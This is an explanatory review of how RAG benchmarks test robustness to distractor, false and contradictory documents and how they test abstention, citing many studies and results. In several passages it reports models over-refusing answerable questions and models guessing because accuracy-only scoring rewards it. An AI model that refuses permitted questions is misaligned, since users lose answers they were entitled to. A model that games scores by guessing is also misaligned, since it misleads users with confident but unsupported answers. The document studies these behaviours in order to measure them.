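| Random document | Draw a passage from the whole collection or from another question's results | An unrelated page in the prompt | Good retrievers seldom return one |
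| High-ranked passage without the answer | Run a retriever and discard every passage that contains the reference answer | Ordinary imperfect search | The passage may give the answer in other words |
| Near miss | Choose a passage about a neighbouring person, date or event | Last year's report, or a person with a similar role | Somebody has to check that it really is a miss |
| Machine-edited passage | Have a program or a language model delete or replace the answer in a gold document | A page that omits the fact or gets it wrong | The rest of the text may not fit the change |

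In *The Power of Noise*, Cuconasu, Filice and colleagues (2024) give an example of a near miss. If someone asks for the colour of Napoleon's horse, a passage about the colour of Joséphine's horse is closely related but useless.

A builder can add several kinds of noise to the documents for the same question. *Enhancing Noise Robustness of Retrieval-Augmented Language Models with Adaptive Adversarial Training* (2024) describes RAG-Bench, which starts from ten Wikipedia passages retrieved for each question and keeps only questions with at least two gold passages. Its three kinds of noise are the most relevant passage that lacks the answer, a passage retrieved for a different question, and a gold passage with the answer replaced by a wrong name.

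Distractors also differ in how misleading they are. Cuconasu, Filice and colleagues (2025), in *Do RAG Systems Suffer From Positional Bias?*, measured this by giving a model one passage and telling it to decline if the passage did not contain the answer:

distracting effect = 1 − probability that the model declines

If a model declines to answer only 10% of the time after reading about Joséphine's horse, the passage has a distracting effect of 0.9. The researchers called any passage above 0.8 a hard distractor. With retrievers that compare vectors, more than 60% of the questions had at least one hard distractor among the first ten results. Better retrievers found more gold passages but also more misleading ones, so a benchmark that uses only random documents is easier than a real search. The measure depends on the model that reads the passage, so if a builder uses one model to select hard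 distractors, the test may be unusually hard for that model.

### Distractors that contain the answer

The usual filter for distractors excludes passages that contain the reference answer as a string. Liu, Lin and colleagues (2023) used this filter in *Lost in the Middle* on questions from Natural Questions. One question asks who got the first Nobel Prize in physics, and the reference answer is "Wilhelm Conrad Röntgen", so a passage that says "W. C. Roentgen" could pass the filter and become a distractor. They acknowledge that some of their distractors may contain a reasonable answer because some questions are ambiguous, but they got similar results when they repeated the experiment on unambiguous questions.

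If a distractor happens to contain the answer, a noise test becomes easier because the model has more evidence than the builder intended, and an abstention test becomes unfair, as RGB found.

To catch these passages, the 2025 study by Cuconasu and colleagues used Claude 3.7 Sonnet to judge each passage against the question and the reference answer. A builder can instead make distractors by deleting the answer from a gold document, which removes the need to guess what a retrieved passage contains. A builder can also run a model on the distractors alone and read the passages for every question it answers correctly with them but not from memory. This check takes little work because only a few questions should need reading.

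### Separating the noise ratio from the amount of evidence

Many benchmarks describe difficulty with a noise ratio, the share of documents in the prompt that are distractors. When the prompt holds a fixed number of documents, such as five in RGB, raising the ratio adds distractors and removes gold documents at the same time, so either change could explain a fall in accuracy.

Random documents can separate the two effects by filling the empty slots. The accuracy figures below are invented for illustration.

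| Run | Gold documents | Distractors | Random documents | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 0 | 0 | 96% |
| B | 1 | 0 | 4 | 91% |
| C | 1 | 4 | 0 | 76% |

A test of noise ratios would compare only runs A and C, at ratios of 0 and 0.8, and show a loss of 20 points. Run B shows that 5 of those points come from losing the repeated evidence and 15 from the distractors. The prompt has five documents in every run, so its length hardly changes.

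The same method can vary the number of gold documents. The builder keeps two distractors and uses one, two or three gold documents, filling any remaining slots with random documents. The noise ratio is 0.4 in all three runs, although the third has three times as much evidence as the first.

Some experiments keep the evidence constant by always using exactly one gold document. Liu and colleagues did this with 10, 20 and 30 documents, but the number of distractors and the prompt length increased together. *Positional Biases Shift as Inputs Approach Context Window Limits* (2025) describes a question-answering test with one answer page among irrelevant ones, at five lengths and three positions. With 100 questions, that makes 1,500 items, and researchers can compare lengths and positions separately.

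### Whether random documents are neutral

In 2024, Cuconasu and colleagues reported that adding random documents could improve accuracy, so such documents may not be neutral filler. They gave four small models questions from Natural Questions with the gold document and various others. When the gold document was next to the question, Llama 2 7B's accuracy was 56.4% with that document alone, 42.8% with one distractor added and 58.6% with 14 random documents added. Random Reddit posts and strings of random words also helped.

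The paper's best-known figure, an improvement of up to 35%, is a relative gain. It comes from a run with four retrieved passages, in which adding 15 random documents raised accuracy from 18.7% to 25.3%, or less than 7 percentage points.

In *The Powerless Noise*, Mazuryk, Dolmans and colleagues (2026) reproduced the results with the original setup, then showed that the setup caused most of the effect. The original instructions asked for an answer of at most five tokens, or "NO-RES" if the documents did not contain one. The program cut off replies after 15 tokens, and the prompt did not use the chat format that some of the models were trained on. With only the gold document, models often wrote "NO-RES" or ran out of tokens. Adding random documents made these failures less common, which looked like an improvement in reading.

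Llama 3 8B was the clearest case. With the gold document alone, 73.6% of its replies were placeholder text, such as a blank line followed by a reminder of the length limit. Mazuryk and colleagues then used the chat format, allowed up to 100 tokens and removed the "NO-RES" instruction. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Model | Original prompt, gold only | Original prompt, 14 random added | Revised prompt, gold only | Revised prompt, 14 random added |
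|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 60.9 | 61.0 | 81.3 | 78.9 |
| Llama 3 8B | 14.6 | 67.9 | 87.0 | 85.1 |
| Mistral 7B | 75.9 | 72.4 | 85.7 | 84.4 |
| Falcon3 7B | 71.3 | 68.6 | 85.7 | 83.2 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 59.6 | 52.3 | 87.1 | 86.8 |

With the revised prompt, adding 14 random documents lowered each model's score by 0.2 to 2.6 points. With another prompt, which told models to say when they were unsure, random documents still raised Qwen2.5's score by about 2 points. For a benchmark builder, random documents are close to neutral filler, provided that the model can answer properly with the gold document alone. Mazuryk and colleagues tested only models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, so a builder who uses a larger model should run the gold-only condition as a check.

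### Four categories of noise in Magic Mushroom

Magic Mushroom lets researchers choose both the kind and the amount of noise. Zhang and colleagues took 7,468 single-fact questions from Natural Questions and 3,925 multi-hop questions from HotpotQA. Each question has ten gold documents, which GPT-4 produced by rewording the original evidence, and 31 noise documents in four categories.

| Category | How Zhang and colleagues made it | Documents per question |
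|---|---|---|
| Distracting | GPT-4 rewrote a gold document and replaced the fact that answers the question | 10 |
| Low quality | Wikipedia passages on the topic, with facts altered or with little content or broken formatting | 7 |
| Inconsequential | Nearby paragraphs from the same Wikipedia page, which GPT-4 checked for accuracy and for the absence of the answer | 7 |
| Irrelevant | Passages from pages belonging to other questions | 7 |

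Document types have different names in different papers, which can mislead a reader who compares benchmarks. Magic Mushroom's "distracting" documents state a wrong answer, so they are counterfactual documents, and its "inconsequential" documents are what most papers call distractors.

In the main test, each prompt contained ten documents, and a program drew the noise at random from all four categories. GPT-4 gave each answer 0, 1, 3 or 5 points, which the researchers converted to a scale of 0 to 100. These are the results on single-fact questions.

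| Model | No noise | 50% noise | 70% noise | 90% noise | All noise | No documents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 84.1 | 73.9 | 59.9 | 44.9 | 18.0 | 36.8 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 81.9 | 75.0 | 68.3 | 58.8 | 28.9 | 54.8 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 72.7 | 62.9 | 41.6 | 27.5 | 7.4 | 16.3 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 84.3 | 79.8 | 74.2 | 52.2 | 14.2 | 41.2 |

All four models did worse with ten noise documents than with no documents, so the noise itself hurt performance. With clean documents, Llama 3.1 70B did slightly worse than the 8B version, while Qwen2.5 72B led the 7B version by about 12 points. At 90% noise, the larger Llama model led by about 14 points and the larger Qwen model by about 25.

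Zhang and colleagues describe 50% noise as a threshold beyond which scores collapse. The cause may be documents that state a wrong answer, which make up about a third of the noise. On average, a prompt at 50% noise has 5 gold documents and 1.6 of these false ones. At 70% the counts are 3 and 2.3, and at 90% they are 1 and 2.9. A model that gives whichever answer appears in more documents would therefore start to fail between 70% and 90%, even if the other noise had no effect. Tests of single categories fit this explanation, since the point of sharp decline moved to about 90% noise without the false documents.

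Zhang and colleagues also claim that 10% false documents are enough to degrade performance significantly, but their evidence is weak. They cite a score of 40.6 for Llama 3.1 8B combined with SKR, a method in which the model first decides whether it needs documents, but that combination scored only 41.5 with no noise. Most of the shortfall came from SKR, which often kept the model from using good documents.

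Llama 3.1 8B scored 75 on one mixture with 30% gold documents and 47 on another, and this difference is the strongest argument for the benchmark's design. Zhang and colleagues based these mixtures on the noise they had found in different subject areas. A developer could measure what the company's own retriever returns and build a matching mixture, which would be more informative than a standard noise ratio.

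### Altered questions and passages in RARE

Users' typing errors can also change what the retriever finds or how the generator interprets the question. RARE, by Zeng, Cao and colleagues (2025), alters both questions and documents. It has 48,322 questions about company filings, economic surveys from the OECD (an organisation of mostly rich countries) and US housing reports. The researchers tested nine models on 6,000 of them.

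They altered each question in four ways, by changing characters, changing words, having a language model rewrite the grammar, and having it add irrelevant information. They also made two altered versions of the gold passages. They translated one into another language and back, which changes the wording but keeps the answer, and deleted the answer from the other. In a separate test, three retrievers each supplied their top three passages for the original question.

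RARE then scores each reply according to whether the model can answer the question without documents. If it can, it must give the right answer whatever the documents contain. If it can't, it must answer when the passage contains the answer and decline otherwise. The table gives the share of replies that followed this rule for six of the nine models.

| Model | All combinations | Altered questions, gold passage | Original question, altered passages | Original question, real retrieval |
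|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 56.6% | 58.6% | 49.9% | 60.2% |
| Qwen3-32B | 55.7% | 63.1% | 46.9% | 59.2% |
| GPT-4.1 | 54.2% | 64.5% | 43.8% | 57.6% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 54.2% | 62.7% | 50.6% | 54.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 42.7% | 54.9% | 47.2% | 33.7% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 42.2% | 61.2% | 39.5% | 35.1% |

Zeng and colleagues' figures show that seven of the nine models did worst with altered documents, though they conclude that all nine did. The other two, Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-4.1-mini, did worse with real retrieval than with altered documents.

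Readers can also easily mistake these scores for the drop in performance caused by the alterations. GPT-4.1 gave the wanted reply to 64.5% of the altered questions, but it would have failed some of the other 35.5% even without the alterations. Its 43.8% score on altered passages combines two skills, reading a reworded passage and responding properly when the answer is missing. A developer would need a separate result for each skill to know what to fix.

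### Where the gold document sits

The order of the documents can affect accuracy even when their content stays the same. In *Lost in the Middle*, Liu and colleagues moved one gold document through a list of distractors and measured accuracy at each position. The 2023 models they tested did best when the gold document came first or last and worst when it was in the middle. The accuracy of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo could fall by more than 20%, and at its worst, with 20 or 30 documents, it was lower than the 56.1% the model scored with no documents. With the gold document alone, the model scored 88.3%.

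Large models now show little of this effect. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models*, repeated the design with 20 documents and the gold document in one of five positions. They measured the percentage-point gap in exact match between each model's best and worst positions.

| Model | English | Average of four languages |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 6.8 | 8.0 |
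| Qwen3-8B | 3.5 | 4.1 |
| Qwen3-235B | 2.3 | 3.2 |
| DeepSeek-V4 | 2.7 | 4.1 |
| GPT-5.2 | 2.1 | 2.2 |

GPT-5.2's gap in English is about ten questions out of 500. The gap is the difference between the best and worst of five results, so one of that size could arise by chance. Some gaps outside English are larger, such as 6.2 points for DeepSeek-V4 in Arabic. These models answered without extended reasoning, and Li and colleagues report that models that reason at length before answering are almost unaffected.

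Where position still affects accuracy, the middle is not always the worst place, contrary to what *Lost in the Middle* would predict. On *MGAL* (2026), a long-document benchmark, Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy is 75.4% when the answer is near the beginning, 77.4% in the middle and 71.8% at the end. GPT-5's three scores are within 1.6 points of each other. *Retrieval Quality at Context Limit* (2025) reports that Gemini 2.5 Flash found all 26 planted facts at every position, even close to its input limit. But that test used simple facts, which are easier to find than one passage among 20 similar ones.

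Small models' accuracy still dips when the gold document is in certain positions. *Make Position Uninformative* (2026) presents a training method to remove this dip from models of 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. During training, the gold document goes into a random slot among 20, and the model learns to give the same answer as when it reads that document alone. The paper also points out that a user can rely only on the accuracy at the worst position, which an average over positions hides.

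Position matters even less when a real retriever supplies the documents. Cuconasu and colleagues first ran a controlled test in 2025 with Qwen2.5 7B, using one gold passage and four weak distractors. Accuracy ranged from 79.0% to 82.7% depending on the gold passage's position. Replacing one weak distractor with a hard one lowered accuracy by about 6 points in the middle slot and about 7 in the last, so the content of the other passages mattered more than the position of the gold passage.

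Cuconasu and colleagues then put the top five retrieved passages in several orders, including two designed around the model's positional bias. No order was significantly better than a random one. For Llama 3.3 70B, all the results were between 74.3% and 75.5%. They explain that gold passages and hard distractors both rank near the top, so moving the top results to a favoured position increases the influence of both. Controlled tests with a single gold passage therefore exaggerate the effect of position on a working system. A benchmark builder should still randomise the order and record it, because a fixed order could favour a small model with a matching positional bias.

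### Documents that are false or contradict each other

The easiest way to make a false document is to replace the answer in a true one, as RGB does by hand. If the replacement doesn't fit the rest of the text, a model can detect the error without knowing the right answer. For example, if "Annie Ernaux" becomes "Haruki Murakami" in a Nobel Prize report that goes on to describe a French writer, a model can notice the mismatch without knowing who won. Magic Mushroom therefore instructs GPT-4 to choose a new name or date that fits the rest of the passage. People can also plant false documents to steer a system's answers, and passing a test built on accidental errors is not evidence that a system can resist them.

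A builder can test contradictions by mixing true and false documents in one prompt. *Evaluating RAG Reliability under Clean, Misleading, and Mixed Retrieval* (Yigit-Sert, 2026) did this with 100 questions from TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions. Without any passages, GPT-4o answered 74 correctly and Llama 3.1 8B answered 49. Each model then received three short passages, of which zero to three were false. Llama 3.1 8B wrote the false passages in the style of Wikipedia. One of them led a model to say that the brain has 97 billion neurons, when the usual estimate is 86 billion.

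Yigit-Sert counted how often a model gave a wrong answer to a question it had answered correctly from memory. She calls this the parametric override rate.

| False passages | GPT-4o | GPT-4o, questions out of 74 | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 of 3 | 37.8% | 28 | 41.7% |
| 1 of 3 | 41.9% | 31 | 47.9% |
| 2 of 3 | 45.9% | 34 | 58.3% |
| 3 of 3 | 56.8% | 42 | 56.3% |

The first row is the most surprising. Given three supposedly correct passages, GPT-4o got 28 questions wrong that it had just answered correctly. With three false passages, it got 42 wrong. A search program had chosen the clean passages from Wikipedia, and nobody checked that they contained the answer. Yigit-Sert suggests that they included noise or incomplete evidence. In some of the 28 cases, GPT-4o may also have described a passage accurately but not matched the reference answer. The increase of 14 errors is therefore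 a better measure of the harm done by false passages than the total of 42.

The prompt told the models to choose the most reliable information if the passages conflicted. But each passage was only a few sentences long, and the false ones were written to sound authoritative, so the models had little basis for judging reliability except memory and the number of passages that agreed.

*Resisting Contextual Interference in RAG via Parametric-Knowledge Reinforcement* (2025) introduces KnowQA, a test set that covers more kinds of conflict, with separate conditions for correct, false, self-contradictory, irrelevant and partly relevant documents. On one set of questions paired with false documents, a model answered 25.8% correctly without the documents and 8.1% with them. After the researchers trained it to fall back on its memory when the documents were misleading, it answered 37.3% correctly. WikiContradict,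 a 2024 benchmark, uses contradictions that occur in Wikipedia itself. These are harder to collect, but they lack the signs of editing that an altered text can have.

### Whether a system should overrule its documents

Benchmark builders disagree about what a system should do with a false document. RGB and RARE require a model to give the true answer from memory, but PRGB inserts changed values into documents and marks a model wrong if it answers from memory.

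The argument for following the documents is that developers use RAG because the model's information is missing or out of date. When a country moves its capital, a new document will contradict the model's memory, and the document is right. A company's price list may also contradict what the model learned from the company's old website. A system that overruled its documents whenever they disagreed with the model's memory would be useless in these cases. It would also be harder to check, because a user could not trace the answer to a source. Chen and colleagues, who built RGB, concede that RAG was not designed to correct documents.

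The case for letting a model overrule retrieved pages is that they often contain errors, especially when they come from the open web. A model that has learned the correct answer but repeats a page's error may make the error more believable than the page did. A user who asks how many neurons the brain has wants the right number and may not read the sources.

Both sides agree that the right behaviour depends on whether the document or the model's memory is correct. A model often can't tell, because an update and an error both look like statements that conflict with what it learned. Even the training method that teaches models to resist false documents is designed to favour the documents' answer when both sources seem reliable, because documents are more likely to be current.

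The choice of questions can determine a test's result without anyone noticing. Yigit-Sert calculated override rates only for questions that the model had answered correctly from memory, so the measure can record only the harm that documents do. It excludes the 26 questions that GPT-4o got wrong from memory, where retrieval could have helped. RGB's counterfactual test has the same bias, because its builders looked for facts that the model already knew.

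A fairer test would include both kinds of conflict. Suppose a benchmark has 100 questions where the document contains an error and 100 where it contains an update that the model has not learned. A model that always follows the documents would get only the questions with updates right, and one that always answers from memory would get only the questions with errors right, so both would score 50%. Only a model that can distinguish the two would do better. If the benchmark had only one kind of question, one of these strategies would get a perfect score. The documents would also need dates and sources, which a careful reader would use to tell errors from updates.

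A system can also report the conflict, telling the user what the source states and that it may be wrong. Such a reply needs two scores, one for reporting the document accurately and one for giving the true answer.

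## Testing whether a model declines when evidence is missing

A search often returns only distractors, and then a RAG system has to decide whether to answer. Abstention is hard to test because benchmark builders need questions that the documents cannot answer and must also catch models that decline too often.

### Making a question unanswerable

Benchmark builders make unanswerable questions in four main ways.

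| Method | Example | Common flaw |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the gold document | Ask about the 2022 Nobel Prize and supply only reports on the 2021 prize | A remaining document may give the answer in other words |
| Remove one of two needed facts | Ask where Bob was born and state only that his mother was born in New York | The missing fact may be easy to guess |
| Add a false premise | Ask about a company's "Mars division" when it has none | Correcting the premise may be as good a reply as declining |
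| Ask about something the collection lacks | Ask about an item that a game gained after the builder saved the collection | The model may have learned the fact in training |

RGB and LIT-RAGBench remove the gold document, and NeoQA also withholds one of the articles that a multi-hop question needs. *Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) defines the documents in a prompt as sufficient if they support some plausible answer to the question. In its example, the question is where Bob was born. Documents that give only his mother's birthplace are insufficient, but they become sufficient if they also state that his mother is Alice and that all of Alice's children were born in New York. The answer need not be true, so a report that wrongly names Murakami as the 2022 Nobel winner is sufficient for a question about who won.

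Joren and colleagues compared the usual check for missing evidence, a search for the reference answer's wording, with human labels on 115 questions. The search found nothing in about a quarter of the cases that people judged sufficient. It agreed with the human labels 81% of the time, compared with 93% for Gemini 1.5 Pro when given a definition of sufficiency and one worked example. The same model labeled the supplied passages insufficient for 55.4% of a sample of questions from the part of MuSiQue that is meant to be answerable. Some of those labels will be wrong, and the researchers had cut the passages to 6,000 tokens, but the generator is clearly not the only cause of low scores on such a dataset.

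Tests with false premises need to distinguish premises that are false from those that are merely impossible to check. In DeclineCraft, the Minecraft benchmark, a player asks how many armour points copper horse armour gives. The answer is 4, but the wiki did not document the item until after the benchmark's cut-off date, and the retrieved passages list only leather, iron, gold and diamond versions. Qwen3 32B replied that no such item existed and that it would give 0 points, but an item's absence from an old collection is not evidence that it doesn't exist now. Thakur and colleagues call this reply a premise denial and do not count it as abstention.

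### Two errors, two rates

A model can fail an abstention test by giving an unsupported answer or by over-abstention. Each error needs its own rate:

unsupported-answer rate = unanswerable questions answered / all unanswerable questions

over-abstention rate = answerable questions declined / all answerable questions

A model that always declines makes the right decision on 0% of answerable questions and 100% of unanswerable ones, and a model that always answers does the reverse. *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully* (2026) explains that AbstentionBench, a collection of 20 datasets, includes both kinds of question for this reason. In that paper's sample, 44.7% of the prompts were unanswerable, so a model that declined every prompt would have made the right decision 44.7% of the time.

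Real models do tend towards always answering or always declining. *Knowing Before Answering* (Huq, Child and colleagues, 2026) tested models on three versions of each of 2,391 questions. One version had the gold document and four distractors, one had five distractors, and one had two gold documents that contradicted each other. Most of the smaller models always answered, whatever the instructions. OLMo 3.1 32B, a larger model, recognised missing evidence 97% of the time but treated only 41% of the answerable questions as answerable, averaged over four prompts.

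A single accuracy figure for such a model depends mostly on how many unanswerable questions the benchmark's builder includes. Based on its figures, OLMo would decide correctly on 69% of questions if half were unanswerable, but on 44% if only one in twenty were. The second mix is probably closer to what a system searching a well-stocked company database would face.

Huq and colleagues also trained a simple classifier on each model's activations, the numbers the model computes while reading the prompt. For OLMo, the classifier identified the right version of the question 90% of the time, compared with 61% for the model's replies. OLMo's activations apparently contained the information needed to decide, but its replies often did not reflect it.

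### When a guess pays

A benchmark can combine the two errors in one score by penalising wrong answers. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point, declining earns 0 and a wrong answer costs k points. If a model has a probability p of being right, its expected score from answering is:

p × 1 + (1 − p) × (−k) = p − k(1 − p)

Declining earns 0, so answering pays only when p − k(1 − p) > 0. Rearranging gives p(1 + k) > k, and therefore:

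p > k / (1 + k)

| Penalty k | Answer only if the chance of being right exceeds | Expected score from an answer that is 60% likely to be right |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (plain accuracy) | 0 | 0.6 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| 3 | 0.75 | −0.6 |
| 4 | 0.8 | −1.0 |
| 9 | 0.9 | −3.0 |

When a benchmark scores only accuracy, a guess with any chance of being right scores higher on average than declining. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) argues that models still invent answers partly because developers choose between them using such scores. An earlier version, *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), points out that retrieval doesn't remove the incentive, because a model still gains by guessing when its search fails. (That version gives the penalty for a confidence threshold of 0.75 as 2, but by the formula it should be 3.) CRAG's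 truthfulness score uses a wrong-answer penalty of k = 1, so it rewards answering only when the answer is more likely right than wrong.

Kalai and colleagues show that a useful safeguard can lower a model's accuracy. They had models answer 4,326 factual questions twice, without supplied documents, and decline when the two answers disagreed. This lowered Grok 4's accuracy from 49% to 36%, but it also cut its wrong answers from about 47% to 15% and raised its score at k = 1 from 0.02 to 0.21.

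Kalai and colleagues also recommend stating the scoring rule in the prompt, so that a model can adjust to the stakes. Four frontier models from late 2025 declined more often as the stated stakes rose, but under rules equivalent to penalties of 3 and 9 points for a wrong answer, all four still scored below zero, which is worse than declining every question. Kalai and colleagues concede that real users rarely state a threshold. A test without the rule in the prompt therefore better shows how a product behaves by default.

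The threshold also assumes that a model can estimate its own chance of being right. In *RefusalBench*, Muhamed, Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) asked models for their confidence and found that more than 73% of the replies came with the maximum rating, although only 40% to 69% of them were right. Joren and colleagues combined a model's confidence with a label for whether the documents were sufficient. Using both to decide when to decline improved accuracy by 2% to 10% on the questions that models from three families answered.

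### Missing and flawed evidence

Joren and colleagues ran their main tests on models from 2024. These are the results, in percent, on the 115 questions that people had labelled.

| Model | Sufficient: correct | Sufficient: declined | Sufficient: wrong | Insufficient: correct | Insufficient: declined | Insufficient: wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 84.1 | 1.6 | 14.3 | 9.6 | 50.0 | 40.4 |
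| GPT-4o | 82.5 | 4.8 | 12.7 | 23.1 | 61.5 | 15.4 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 85.7 | 11.1 | 3.2 | 9.6 | 53.8 | 36.5 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 71.4 | 3.2 | 25.4 | 9.6 | 55.8 | 34.6 |

The first three models were about equally accurate with sufficient documents, but GPT-4o gave far fewer wrong answers than the other two when the documents were insufficient. Only about 50 questions were in the insufficient group, so a gap of a few points there means little. The gap between GPT-4o and Gemini is larger, at about 13 questions.

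RefusalBench tests more kinds of flaw. Muhamed and colleagues started with 100 questions for a single-document benchmark and 100 for a multi-document one, all of which the strongest models they tested had answered correctly. Language models then altered the questions or their documents, following 176 written instructions. The six flaws are ambiguous wording, contradictions, missing information, false premises, a mismatch in detail (such as asking for a city's average income when the text gives two salaries), and requests for an opinion that facts can't settle. Each flaw comes in three strengths. At the lowest, a competent reader could still answer, so the model should too. At the other two, the model should reply with a code that gives the reason for declining.

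Claude Sonnet 4 had the best refusal accuracy on the single-document benchmark, at 73.0%, and DeepSeek-R1 had the best on the multi-document one, at 47.4%. A refusal counts only if the model gives the right reason, and models often chose "missing information" for other flaws. GPT-4o failed to decline only 4.3% of the flawed single-document questions, but it named the right reason just 54.1% of the time. Refusal accuracy therefore understates how often models decline, although they did answer many more flawed questions when they had several documents.

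GPT-4o's caution also led it to wrongly decline more than 60% of the answerable questions. Models that gave fewer unsupported answers usually declined more answerable questions (a correlation of −0.78). These over-abstention rates are probably higher than they would be on ordinary questions, because the answerable questions here are the mildly flawed ones. RefusalBench's prompt may also encourage caution. When Thakur and colleagues used it on DeclineCraft, models declined many answerable questions there too.

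### Evidence that is present but false

An instruction to decline when evidence is missing does not protect a system from false evidence. In *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context*, Setiawan (2026) tested three small models of 3.8 to 8 billion parameters on questions from Natural Questions and HotpotQA, each with five passages. The passages were all gold in one condition and all distractors in another. In the misleading condition, four were distractors and the fifth was a gold passage with the answer replaced by a wrong one. For instance, "Tami Lynn" became "Anne Archer" in a passage about who sang a song.

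The table gives the share of questions answered, averaged over the three models and two datasets. The averages for missing evidence are calculated from Setiawan's separate results.

| Instructions or extra check | Gold passages | Evidence missing | Misleading passage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only from the passages | 91.7% | 6.2% | 58.2% |
| Also decline if they are insufficient | 79.3% | 0.3% | 41.6% |
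| Also reason about sufficiency first | 78.5% | 0.0% | 37.8% |
| Decline if the answer conflicts with the model's confident answer from memory | 33.4% | 0.1% | 13.3% |

With the instruction to decline, the models almost never answered when the evidence was missing, but they answered 41.6% of the misleading questions, and 63% of those answers repeated the planted name. The altered passage is sufficient by Joren and colleagues' definition, so the models were mostly following the prompt. Setiawan similarly concludes that such a prompt tests whether the evidence is sufficient, not whether it is correct. RGB's warning about factual errors would be worth testing on Setiawan's questions.

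Checking answers against the model's memory lowered the answer rate on misleading questions to 13.3%, but it also discarded about half of the correct answers the models had given with gold passages. This check works poorly with small models because they know so little. On the questions with misleading versions, the three models were right only 12.0% of the time without documents. Setiawan did not test larger models, which have more knowledge to check against.

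### Questions outside the collection

Unlike the studies above, where a researcher chose the passages, a test of a finished product can ask about something its collection lacks. In *Why RAGs Hallucinate*, do Rosario, Younes and Pires (2026) loaded the same 1,000 web documents into three commercial RAG systems in August 2026 and asked 1,000 short factual questions, three times each. Each document was supposed to answer one question, but 18 turned out not to. The researchers kept those 18 questions to test abstention and counted every answer to them as a violation.

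All three researchers work for CustomGPT.ai, which sells one of the systems, and they state this in the paper. Language models from three companies graded the answers without knowing which system had written them, and the team released the full logs.

| System | Correct, all questions | Declined | Correct when it answered | Answered an out-of-collection question | Score at k = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
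| OpenAI, with GPT-5.4 | 94.8% | 3.3% | 98.0% | 22.2% | 0.862 |
| Google, with Gemini 3 Flash | 96.8% | 0.2% | 97.0% | 98.1% | 0.793 |
| CustomGPT.ai, with Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 86.6% | 11.1% | 97.5% | 16.7% | 0.767 |
| GPT-5.4 without retrieval | 28.6% | 16.0% | 34.0% | – | −1.933 |

The three RAG systems were 97.0% to 98.0% accurate on the questions they answered, but the share of questions they declined ranged from 0.2% to 11.1%. Google's system ranks first on plain accuracy, while OpenAI's ranks first on the penalised score at every penalty k from 1 to 9. Google's system drops from second at k = 1 to last of the three at k = 9.

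The vendor's product has the lowest violation rate, but that is weak evidence that it is the most careful, because it differs from OpenAI's system by only one question out of 18, which could easily be chance. The other two systems also received a prompt telling them to decline when the collection lacked the answer, while CustomGPT.ai's platform had no place for one. Do Rosario and colleagues consider this a handicap for their product, which declined most often even without the prompt. Because of this difference, the abstention rates reflect the prompts as well as the products.

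Most of CustomGPT.ai's refusals in the logs were over-abstention. Of its 334 refusals over the three runs, 45 were on out-of-collection questions and 289 were on questions the collection could answer, an over-abstention rate of about 10%. OpenAI's rate, calculated the same way, is about 2%. In 258 of the 289 cases, CustomGPT.ai's retrieval had returned no sources, so declining was reasonable, and a developer should fix the retriever rather than make the model less cautious.

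Thakur and colleagues asked more out-of-collection questions, 300 alongside 700 answerable ones, and tested 27 models in 40 configurations, counting extended reasoning on and off separately. A single retrieval of five passages raised the rate of correct abstention in 38 configurations, compared with no retrieval. Joren and colleagues found that retrieval made models decline less, with Gemini 1.5 Pro's refusals falling from 100% to 18.6% once it had documents. The two results don't necessarily conflict, because Thakur and colleagues counted only questions that should have stayed unanswered. Joren and colleagues counted refusals over all questions, including those that the documents had made answerable, so some of the drop is desirable.

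Letting models request up to two further rounds of retrieval reduced correct abstention in 30 of the 40 configurations and barely changed accuracy on the answerable questions (68.5% to 69.3%). Extra passages on a related subject may make a model more willing to answer even when they don't contain the missing fact. Without retrieval, extended reasoning lowered correct abstention for 8 of the 13 models that allowed it to be switched on and off, mostly because they began to deny that the new item existed. The reasoning result changes if these denials count as abstention, but the retrieval results hold under either scoring rule.

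### Right answers from memory

These studies differ in how they treat a model that correctly answers from parametric knowledge when its documents do not contain the answer. Do Rosario and colleagues count such an answer as a violation, as RGB does. They reason that a company buys a RAG system to answer from its own files or decline. They tested only public facts, but hypothesize that a system that answers these from memory may invent answers about private contracts or medical records, which are absent from its training data. Won, An and Lee (2026), in *Sieve and Sage*, also prefer a refusal to an unsupported answer, especially in medicine and other expert fields, where a refusal can prompt a further search.

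Joren and colleagues take the user's perspective and want a system to answer correctly when the documents and the model's own knowledge are together sufficient, and to decline only when they are not. In one example, the question is which role the star of the film "Claudine's Return" played in a television series. The documents listed the actresses but not the role, and the model supplied it. The stronger models answered 35% to 62% of questions correctly despite insufficient documents, though some of those answers were lucky guesses or labelling errors.

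The size of the penalty for a wrong answer, k, partly settles this disagreement. Google's system answered 53 of the 54 out-of-collection trials, 33 correctly and 20 incorrectly. If correct answers from memory earned full credit, those trials would add 33 − 20 = 13 points at k = 1, so answering would be better. At k = 4 they would add 33 − 80 = −47 points, so declining would be better even by the user's standard. The disagreement is therefore greatest when the penalty is small or the model's memory is very reliable.

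Whether a model should decline also depends on its instructions. Joren and colleagues' prompt told models to use "only the provided search results", yet their scoring accepted correct answers from memory. A model that followed the instruction could therefore score lower than one that ignored it. Benchmark builders can avoid this by stating in the prompt whether memory is allowed and scoring by the same rule. DeclineCraft allows memory but avoids the conflict because its unanswerable questions concern facts too recent to be in either the model's memory or the documents. These questions measure abstention cleanly, but they can't show whether a model that knows the answer would follow an instruction to use only the documents.

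A system could satisfy both sides by stating that the documents lack the answer and then giving one labeled as coming from memory. *MARO* (2026), a study of question answering over Korean policy reports, notes that most abstention benchmarks have no category for replies that decline and then answer anyway, and adds one. Without it, the same reply can count as a refusal, a right answer or a violation, depending on which sentence the grader weighs more heavily.

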